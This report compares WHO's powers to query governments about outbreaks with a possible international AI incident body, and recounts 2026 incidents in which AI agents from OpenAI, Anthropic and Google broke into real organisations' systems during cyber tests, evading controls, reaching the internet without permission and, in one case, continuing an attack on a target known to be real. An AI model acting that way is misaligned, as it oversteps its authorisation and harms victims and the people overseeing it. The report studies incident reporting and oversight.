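Doctors in Wuhan were best placed to correct the official account, but they had a reason to keep quiet. Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist there, had warned colleagues about the cases in an online chat group on 30 December. On 3 January, the day China answered WHO, police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. He died of COVID-19 the following month. WHO already knew about the cluster from the press, but it needed doctors like Li to say whether nurses were falling ill. After his reprimand, few of them would have wanted to write to WHO.

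Some of WHO's later questions to China are still unanswered. In 2025 its scientific advisory group on the origins of the virus reported that WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories, but had not received them. The 24-hour rule concerns the status of an event, so it gives WHO little to rely on when it asks how an outbreak began several years earlier.

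### Proposals to let WHO act sooner

The Panel thought the IHR were part of the problem because they "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". It contrasted digital surveillance, which had spotted the Wuhan outbreak within a day, with the slow pace of confidentiality and verification under the regulations. It wanted the Assembly to give WHO explicit authority to publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without governments' prior approval. It also wanted WHO to be able to investigate such outbreaks in any country, with access to sites at short notice, samples of the pathogen and standing visas for its experts. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* describes these proposals as part of a call for overhauled alert rules and a new international convention.

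Access to Wuhan would have helped much more than the authority to publish. WHO could already inform other governments about an unofficial report without the affected state's consent. All WHO could have published on 3 January 2020 was that there were 44 cases of pneumonia with an unknown cause, and it published that within two days anyway. A team that reached the hospitals in the first week of January could have asked the staff whether any of them were sick, but governments had refused in 2005 to give WHO a right of entry.

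The Panel also argued that WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus spread between people until someone showed otherwise. The criticism is fair, but WHO could have given this advice under its existing powers. The Panel does not blame WHO alone for the slow early response. It calls February 2020 "a lost month" because most governments did little even after the Director-General declared an emergency of international concern on 30 January. A faster alert system is of limited use if governments don't act on its alerts.

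In January 2022 the United States proposed detailed amendments to Articles 9 and 10. It wanted to delete the sentence in Article 9 that obliges WHO to consult the state and attempt to obtain verification before acting on an unofficial report. Under its version of Article 10, WHO would have to request verification and offer its help within 24 hours of receiving the information. If the state did not accept the offer within 48 hours, this would count as a refusal. WHO would then have to share what it knew with other states immediately, if the risk was large enough to justify it. A state could no longer have delayed WHO by considering its offer indefinitely, although it could still have accepted and then delayed the experts' visas.

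Governments had two kinds of objection to such changes, the first of which concerned sovereignty. If WHO did not have to consult a state, the state would lose the chance to be heard before its neighbours closed their borders, and WHO would be acting on the word of people the state might regard as troublemakers. Poorer countries had the most to fear, because a ministry with few laboratories may need more than two days to find out what is happening in a remote district. In May 2022 Botswana, speaking for the African states, asked the Assembly not to rush the amendments. The Assembly adopted only procedural changes that year, mainly to bring future amendments into force sooner, and left the rest to a working group, which received over 300 proposals.

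The other objection is practical. Most of the bird flu rumours that WHO followed up in 2004 were false, and disproving one took over a week on average. If WHO had told every government about each rumour after two days, it would have spread alarm about many outbreaks that did not exist, and governments might have learned to ignore its warnings.

This objection is weak against the 48-hour limit. The American text applied the limit to the offer of help, so a ministry still waiting for test results could protect itself by accepting the offer. WHO would also have had to judge that the risk was large enough. The objection is stronger against deleting the duty to consult. A telephone call to the ministry takes very little time, and the ministry may already have a negative test. Since Article 9 requires only an attempt at verification, deleting the duty would have saved WHO a few hours but antagonised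 the people whose help it needed next.

### What governments adopted in 2024

The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its yearly meeting, after negotiations that had nearly collapsed. The amendments included very little of the American plan for questioning states.

| Subject | US proposal, 2022 | Text adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the state before acting on an unofficial report | WHO no longer has to | WHO still has to |
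| WHO's deadline for requesting verification | 24 hours | None |
| The state's deadline for accepting help | 48 hours | None |
| After the state declines help | WHO must share what it knows | WHO "should" share what it knows |

In the last row, "should" replaces "may" from the 2005 rules. "Should" is weaker than "shall", which the IHR use for binding duties, but it shifts the burden of explanation from officials who want to tell other governments to officials who want to keep quiet. The conditions about the size of the risk and the state's views remain, so a cautious Director-General can still find reasons to wait.

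The change would have made no difference in January 2020, because China never declined WHO's help. It answered WHO's questions and agreed to a visit, but gave incomplete information.

Another amendment may do more to speed up answers. Each state must now have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the regulations are carried out across its government, either alongside the focal point that WHO contacts or combined with it. Focal points often lack the standing to get information from other ministries or to send it abroad without permission. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, a review of global surveillance, cites an analysis that describes the new authorities as potentially transformative for this reason. That seems plausible where a government's offices are disorganised, but the new authority is part of the government, so it does not help when the government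 itself wants to delay.

The amendments also introduced the "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing emergency of international concern. It requires, among other things, that a communicable disease is spreading widely across several states, or is at high risk of doing so. An event will normally reach that point long after WHO has asked its first question. A new committee of states will oversee how governments apply the rules, but it can only help and advise them, not punish them. A state that withholds information still breaches a binding duty, so the same review's description of reporting as "ultimately voluntary" is accurate only about enforcement.

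### Which states the amendments bind

WHO formally notified states that they had ten months from 19 September 2024 to reject the amendments, which came into force for most states on 19 September 2025. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had a later timetable because they had rejected the 2022 procedural changes. They had until 19 March 2026 to object, and the amendments were due to take effect on 19 September 2026 for any of the four that did not.

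*Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* counts eleven states that rejected the amendments outright. These states remain under the earlier text, so WHO still "may" share information if one of them declines its help. The practical difference is small, but the reasons these governments gave show how they felt about being questioned at all.

The United States announced on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, that it was rejecting the amendments. The Trump administration had begun to leave WHO that January, but the State Department held that the amendments would still bind the country unless it rejected them. Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025) reports that the health secretary, Robert Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the amendments could interfere with the country's sovereign right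 to make its own health policy. They also complained that the amendments did too little about WHO's exposure to political influence and censorship during epidemics, especially from China.

These two complaints are hard to satisfy together. To override Chinese censorship, WHO would need more power over governments, which the United States had asked for in 2022, under President Biden. That power would also apply to an outbreak in Texas. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the amendments were clear about the sovereignty of member states and that WHO could not order lockdowns or similar measures. He was right about the text, since nothing in the amended Articles 9 and 10 deals with a state's health policy.

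New Zealand also formally rejected the amendments. The New Zealand College of Public Health Medicine's *NZ's Rejection Of Amendments To WHO's International Health Regulations Ill-Advised* calls the decision contrary to the national interest. A small trading country depends heavily on early news of outbreaks elsewhere, and it has little to gain from weaker rules for everyone else.

### Tanzania and the missing test results

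Three cases from about the same time or later show how the power works when WHO speaks publicly as well as questioning governments privately. The dates come from WHO's own statements.

On 10 September 2019, during an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO's routine surveillance picked up unofficial reports that a person with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. The next day WHO heard, again unofficially, that a test in Tanzania had been positive, and then that someone who had been in contact with the patient was ill. WHO asked the government for information, and on 14 September Tanzania officially replied that it had no Ebola.

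WHO wanted the clinical details, the test results and a second test at an outside laboratory, not just a denial. Tanzania did not provide them despite several requests. On 21 September WHO took the unusual step of complaining publicly that it had received too little information to form a view of what had caused the illness.

The government reacted angrily and summoned WHO's representative to explain the statement. On 18 October, Tanzania told WHO that it had tested 17 samples for Ebola since the epidemic in Congo began, two of them in September, and that all were negative. Publicity may have prompted this answer, but the answer took four weeks and only summarized the results.

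Tanzania may well have been telling the truth, and no Ebola outbreak followed. Without the samples, WHO could not tell whether the denial was honest, so it had to leave its suspicion on the public record for a month. That was unfair to Tanzania if the tests really were negative, but the government could have cleared itself within days by sending a sample abroad.

Tanzania's next refusal was longer and far more open. In the spring of 2020 it stopped publishing its COVID-19 figures after 509 cases. In February 2021 Tedros publicly called on the government to resume reporting, without success. Everyone already knew the virus was in Tanzania, so the appeal revealed nothing that might have embarrassed President John Magufuli, who had played down the disease. He died that March, and his successor, Samia Suluhu Hassan, resumed reporting some months later.

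### Sick children in northern China

At a press conference on 13 November 2023, China's health ministry reported a rise in respiratory illness, which it attributed to the end of COVID-19 restrictions and to known pathogens. On 21 November, ProMED and news media reported clusters of undiagnosed pneumonia in children in northern China. WHO could not tell whether the clusters were part of the same rise or something new.

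WHO requested clinical details and laboratory results through the IHR on 22 November and announced the request the same day. Chinese officials and doctors from a Beijing children's hospital held a teleconference with WHO on 23 November. They provided the data and said they had found no unusual or new pathogen. Hospital admissions had risen since May because of a common bacterial pneumonia and since October because of several known viruses.

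This was the procedure at its best, with an unofficial report on Tuesday, a question on Wednesday and an answer with figures on Thursday. China had taken two days to answer WHO's more discreet first question about Wuhan. The public announcement may explain the faster reply in 2023, but so may the reassuring data, which a government wants to release quickly, especially when newspapers everywhere are comparing the news to Wuhan. The case shows that China could answer within a day, but not whether publicity would speed up an answer from a government with something to hide.

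### Marburg in Kagera

Marburg virus causes a haemorrhagic fever similar to Ebola. On 10 January 2025 WHO received what it called reliable reports from sources inside Tanzania of six suspected cases, including five deaths, in the north-western region of Kagera. By the next day the count was nine suspected cases and eight deaths. WHO told other governments through its restricted website on 13 January and the public on 14 January, before Tanzania had confirmed any cases.

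On 15 January the health minister, Jenista Mhagama, said that laboratory tests had found no Marburg. Tedros then travelled to Tanzania. On 20 January, with Tedros beside her in Dodoma, the capital, President Hassan announced that a patient in Kagera had tested positive. Tanzania had confirmed the outbreak ten days after the first report to WHO and five days after denying it. When the outbreak ended in March, WHO counted two confirmed and eight probable cases, and all ten people had died.

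The order of events suggests that publicity helped change the government's answer. The government spoke publicly about the suspected cases only after WHO had done so, and a visit from the Director-General made it awkward to keep denying them. But the announcement also followed a positive test, and the tests behind the earlier denial may really have been negative. Most of the people who had probably had the disease were already dead, so the laboratory could test only those who remained. The government had itself announced a Marburg outbreak in Kagera in 2023, so it did not always prefer to hide the disease.

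WHO acted quite differently in 2025 than it had in 2019. It went public four days after the first unofficial report, rather than eleven. It did not name its sources, which mattered a good deal because few people in the region could have known about the deaths and the samples. It also told other governments within three days. The amended text would not come into force for another eight months, so WHO did this under the old rule that it "may" do so.

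## 2025 and 2026: how AI incidents come to light, and who can ask about them

WHO heard about the deaths in Kagera from people inside Tanzania, and it could question the country's government. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does damage, the company that developed it usually has the best records, and the government of the company's home country may know nothing. There is also less agreement on what to report than there is for outbreaks. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count any event that caused or could have caused harm as an incident, but they note that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025.

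In the summer of 2026 several developers discovered that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. Four of these cases are documented well enough to show who knew what and when, and no government was the first to know in any of them.

### Four break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, an intruder entered part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The company detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to a system of autonomous agents. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model the agents used. It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one.

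The agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to a store of Hugging Face credentials, and the next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that they had already been cancelled (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the culprit by comparing evidence that neither had understood alone. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

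Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, 46 days before the breach, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff investigated an alert, traced it to a test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later.

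The other break-in happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed billions of past runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

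Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next fortnight from emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November. OpenAI had written to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. By then a minister's staff worried that OpenAI would go public first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask it to agree not to. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

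The third case involves Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that makes the Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. The company examined 141,006 test runs and within a day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, run by the security firm Irregular, connected to the internet. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

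Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also during an Irregular test. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the test's fictional company shared its name with a real one. Irregular says that in late July it notified the developers concerned. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, but the article doesn't give a date.

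| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Affected parties told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July (had already noticed) | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
| Google's test | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September |

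The delays in days are calculated from these dates. Anthropic and Google gave only a month, so their figures are ranges. Anthropic's figures are for its earliest incident.

| Incident | Event to developer's knowledge | Knowledge to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 5 (victim), 10 (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | At most 54 | At least 29 | 97 |
| Anthropic's tests | 85–114 | 3 | 91–120 |
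| Google's test | About 60–90 | Unknown | 110–140 |

The Hugging Face incident became public sooner than the others because the victim noticed it. The public learned of the other three only after three months or more, whereas WHO in the late 1990s heard of a typical outbreak within 18 days. Four cases are too few for a proper comparison, and they leave out any incidents that are still unknown. But in all three slow cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew. If developers had to report an incident within 24 hours of finding it, Australia would have heard about a month sooner, but the first eight weeks of delay would have remained.

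After an incident was discovered, the companies' responses varied more than they needed to. Within three days, while still investigating, Anthropic told the victims it could reach. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it was validating the facts. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Disclosure of the Medicare incident would have missed even the longer target, assuming that the count starts when the security team records an incident.

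The discoveries also depended on one another. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers within days. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review it had begun because of the Hugging Face case. One victim's good monitoring may therefore have led to the discovery of all four cases, although OpenAI's own alert of 19 July might have had the same result a little later.

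### What each witness can see

Developers have the fullest evidence, because they can keep a transcript of every step an agent takes. Anthropic could tell from its transcripts that one model continued an attack after identifying its target as real and that another stopped. But someone has to search the transcripts to find incidents, and a first search can miss some. Anthropic later raised its count from three incidents to four. In a wider scan, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

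Developers also decide how to describe what they find. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Google said that its model had "acted appropriately" because it stopped once it had identified the companies as real. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) adds that Google thought public disclosure unwarranted because the model had done no harm, and that the company compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to look for its weaknesses, and there is no sign that these three had. Google may be right that the damage was slight, but outsiders can't check this without the transcripts.

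A testing contractor sees less of each model than its developer does, but it can compare incidents across companies. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Irregular as the common factor in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google later became the fourth company involved. Each developer could see only its own runs and might reasonably have taken a faulty test for an isolated mishap. Irregular was in a position to see the pattern, but it also had clients and a reputation to protect. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges "a few interactions" in which internet access was mistakenly available. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the company never said how many there were.

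Victims can show what an intruder took, and they have little reason to protect the developer, but they can't be relied on to notice an intrusion. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed before an Australian parliamentary committee that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without his company's email. Victims that do notice an intrusion may not realise that an AI was involved. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, as they would any other malware.

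Journalists made the Google case public. They can publish without a developer's consent, and a company that expects a story has a reason to give its own version. But journalists need a lead, and a company may decline to answer them. In the Medicare case, ABC News obtained OpenAI's email only after the government had received it.

Outside researchers can check a developer's account of an incident if the developer gives them access. OpenAI gave two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to material on the Hugging Face breach, and they published 91 pages of analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The three earlier warnings fall outside those dates. The public knows about them because OpenAI, to its credit, described them itself, but the independent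 review could not establish whether there had been others. Government testers are in a somewhat stronger position. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of a Claude model, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to disclose it.

Developers have no record of some incidents. Gomez and Machado tested their proposals in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* against real cases and found that only intelligence services and investigative journalists had detected certain state-run influence campaigns. A system that relied entirely on developer disclosures would have missed these campaigns.

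### Employees

No published account credits an employee with exposing any of the four incidents, yet OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A worried engineer in late May could have reported them outside the company through either of two existing channels.

The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People who work for or with a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish, and the office can send them questions through the same secure inbox. From August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive also protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act. WHO has never offered doctors who report outbreaks a channel and protections as clear as these.

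California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer from another team who saw the agents' messages might not qualify. Apparently, nobody at a contractor such as Irregular would qualify either.

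Both channels are weakest where an international body would most need them. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information intact. California law cannot permit anyone to reveal federal secrets. An engineer in San Francisco or Shenzhen can fill in the AI Office's form, but European law gives them little protection if their employer dismisses them. Neither channel leads to an international organisation, and neither law clearly protects a person who writes to one.

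### When developers must report

As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules require companies to report illegal content and to give users a way to complain. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. California later joined them with SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office must also accept reports from the public.

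It is doubtful that SB 53 covered any of the four break-ins. Three of its four categories of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but it is unclear whether they did so by deception in the legal sense.

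Gomez and Machado criticise rules of this kind on three grounds. First, a developer that initially sees a danger, such as the theft of a model, often can't see the harm that follows elsewhere. If the duty to report begins only with confirmed harm, the report may arrive too late for anyone to act. Second, rules that cover single events miss patterns. Four faulty tests at four companies could each fall below the threshold, although together they point to an industry-wide problem. Third, some rules use legal wording that staff can't apply under time pressure, such as the AI Act's reference to infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights.

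Their alternative is a sequence of eight questions. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the case is within scope, which excludes military uses. The third identifies certain dangers that should be reported straight to other governments before any harm is confirmed, including the theft of a model and a developer's loss of control. The other five cover whether the event is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether several countries are needed to contain it, whether irreversible harm extends to other countries, and whether a near miss has revealed a risk that others share. The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified at the third question, and the Irregular tests at the last. The scheme still depends on whoever applies it having the necessary information, which Gomez and Machado admit is scattered among companies that do not share it.

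Wei and Heim study incident reporting in nine other industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They compare the systems by their purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. They recommend collecting reports from several groups, since one group rarely sees everything. A study of aircraft striking wildlife in the United States estimated that 91% of collisions were reported to the aviation authority. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

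They also warn against using one system both to learn from incidents and to punish, because people report fewer mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Without OpenAI's email, the Australian government would probably not have learned of the Medicare breach, but the email also led to a taskforce that considered whether the company had committed a crime. Another developer might conclude that it would lose less by staying silent, much as India's neighbours might have in 1994. But Albanese complained chiefly about the delay and about the inbox OpenAI had chosen, so a developer that telephoned the right official within a week would have had less to fear.

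### Who can demand an answer

The European Commission has the clearest power to ask about AI incidents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A newspaper story can prompt a request just as an official report can. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI says that the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype never meant for release, so it could contest a request about that model. It would have a weaker case for contesting a request about the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already selling that one.

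American states mostly wait for companies to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to do so. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots. The FTC's remit is commercial conduct, and an intrusion into a foreign government's website would be hard to fit within it.

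Parliaments can question companies in public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon travelled from the United States to tell an Australian committee that his company's response "was not good enough". He said the company had learned to warn people even when it had only partial information. By then, Information Age reports, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. The committee had no transcripts to check either company's account against. A parliament can also question its own government. The public learned from documents requested by Senator Fatima Payman that Services Australia took nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office.

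All these powers let a government question a company, or a parliament question its own government. Questions between governments depend on diplomacy. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel through which each can ask the other about AI incidents. Only those two states can use it, both have leading AI developers to protect, and no international organisation receives the answers.

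### International bodies and the OECD's monitor

No international body has a specific power to question a state about an AI incident and a right to an answer, as WHO has for outbreaks, but some have similar powers. The European Commission can take an EU member state to court for failing to apply the AI Act, but this covers only 27 states, and they keep control of their national security. The Council of Europe's convention on AI provides for periodic reports on how states apply it, which is different from asking about a single event. The United Nations Security Council may investigate any situation that could lead to international friction, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it is unlikely to press either of them about an incident. WHO could ask about an outbreak caused with the help of AI, though it would be asking about the disease.

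The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the closest equivalent to WHO's daily search for signals. Its AI incident monitor, launched in 2023, scans the web for press reports and sorts them. Software summarises each event and classifies it as an incident, in which an AI system has caused harm, or a hazard, in which it could. Each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

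The results are a useful index to the news but a poor count of incidents, because the same events can appear more than once. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), dated 10 August, covers the Irregular tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Anthropic's part of those events again. Errors in the press can also carry over into the results. The OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* calls Anthropic's Mythos model "Mitos". It also classifies a government's trade decision as an AI hazard.

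Other public collections have similar limits. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach under 18 June, the day it happened, but its entry is based on press reports that appeared three months later. Wei and Heim find that such databases often lack enough detail for people to learn from an incident and get little support from companies or governments. Eight of the nine industries they studied do not rely on independent databases alone.

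The OECD doesn't ask governments to verify entries in its monitor, and it doesn't need to, because the monitor only records what the press has reported and the disclaimer says the OECD doesn't vouch for it. WHO has to know whether an outbreak is real because it may warn other countries, whereas the OECD's monitor isn't used to send warnings. The OECD would also have little to rely on if it did ask. Its founding convention commits members to supply the information it needs for its work, but sets no deadline for answering questions about incidents and names no office to receive them. Many governments couldn't answer anyway until they had questioned a company themselves. In the Google case, the OECD would have had nothing to ask about until September, because no newspaper covered it for about four months.

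## Could an AI body question states? The WHO procedure applied to AI

No international AI body has WHO's powers to question governments. One that did would collect reports much as the OECD's monitor does, then ask a government whether they were true. The treaty creating it would have to settle which events it may ask about, how it screens reports, whom it asks, when the answer is due, what counts as an answer, how it protects its sources and what happens when a state does not reply. WHO's rules are a usable model for most of this but a poor one for the deadline, because an AI developer often knows about an incident when its government does not.

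### Which events it may ask about

The body's staff would need a definition they could apply to a newspaper story on the day it appeared. Governments have not agreed on one, even for the most alarming incidents. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

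Specialists disagree about where the threshold should lie. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several on the channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

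The IHR avoid this problem with two thresholds. WHO can look into any occurrence that could lead to disease, but states must notify it only of events that may be an emergency of international concern. An AI treaty could copy this. The AI body might be allowed to ask about any case in which an AI system enters, damages or takes over something that its developer or user had no right to interfere with, if the effects could reach another country. States would have to notify the body of only the most serious of these cases.

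The definition should cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents. In the first days of an incident nobody may know which it is, and the IHR apply to an outbreak whether or not someone caused it on purpose. The definition should probably exclude flaws that have not yet led to an incident. Wei and Heim separate these dangerous conditions in a system from incidents. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, concerns three security holes that researchers found in Google's products and that Google then patched. If an AI body had asked the American government about them, the government would have had little to add.

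### Screening the reports

The eight questions in Gomez and Machado's post summarise a longer paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), in which Gomez and colleagues narrowed 27 possible criteria to eight and arranged them in a flowchart. Each case ends as an escalation to international level, an alert or a discard.

The assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and how confident they can be in the answer. They drop a case only if they are at least moderately confident that AI played no part. If confidence is low, the case stays open while someone looks for better evidence. This suits early reports, which are often vague about whether AI was a cause.

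Next come three dangers that justify immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet suffered harm:

- A model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up a trained system), and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.

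The IHR provide a precedent, since states must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox or SARS.

If none of the three applies, the assessor looks for related incidents and judges them together. Two incidents with the same technical cause, such as a shared software component, count as related if they happened within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days for systems that people use in a similar way and about 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, because these links take longer to notice. The assessor then rates the harm on a five-level scale in ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and escalates if a rating is 4 or 5.

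Milder cases can still qualify if several countries must act together to stop the incident from spreading, or if irreversible harm in one country affects others. To measure irreversibility, Gomez and colleagues use a number D between 0 and 1, the share of the change that nobody can undo. They assess it separately for four tasks: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring the society around it. They put the total damage at

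I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

where C is the cost per affected party, N is the number of parties and Cᵣ is the cost of reaching a new stable state. Nobody knows D at the start, so the assessor uses the worst value compatible with the first report. If the developer cannot regain control, D is automatically 1 for the two remaining tasks. A near miss that reveals a weakness other developers may share leads to an alert.

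Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten real incidents. Five ended in escalation, including an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Claude. Two ended as alerts and three as discards. Ten cases is a small sample, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some differently.

Some of the results also fit poorly with the rules. The test discarded the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets because it was military. The post gives military use as an example of what falls outside the scheme, but the paper doesn't exclude military use or any other field. The test also discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, though the rule for weak evidence would seem to keep that case open.

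The time windows would work badly for incidents discovered late. Google's break-ins happened in May 2026 and Anthropic's earliest in April, both in tests run by Irregular. Even if faulty test environments count as a shared technical cause, the 30-day window might not group these incidents, depending on dates the companies have not published. A window that ran from discovery would group them, because both companies learned of their incidents within about a week of each other in late July. The EU's rules for banks, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent, group related computer failures over six months.

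A larger difficulty is that the flowchart was built to decide when governments should act together, and an AI body would first need to decide when to ask. Its staff usually could not tell from a newspaper story whether a developer still had control or how bad the harm was, and would be asking to find out. WHO faces the same problem, which the IHR solve with the phrase "may constitute". The AI body could similarly send a question whenever any of the later criteria might be met. Gomez and colleagues' rules would then be more useful for judging the reply.

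### Whom to ask, and how soon

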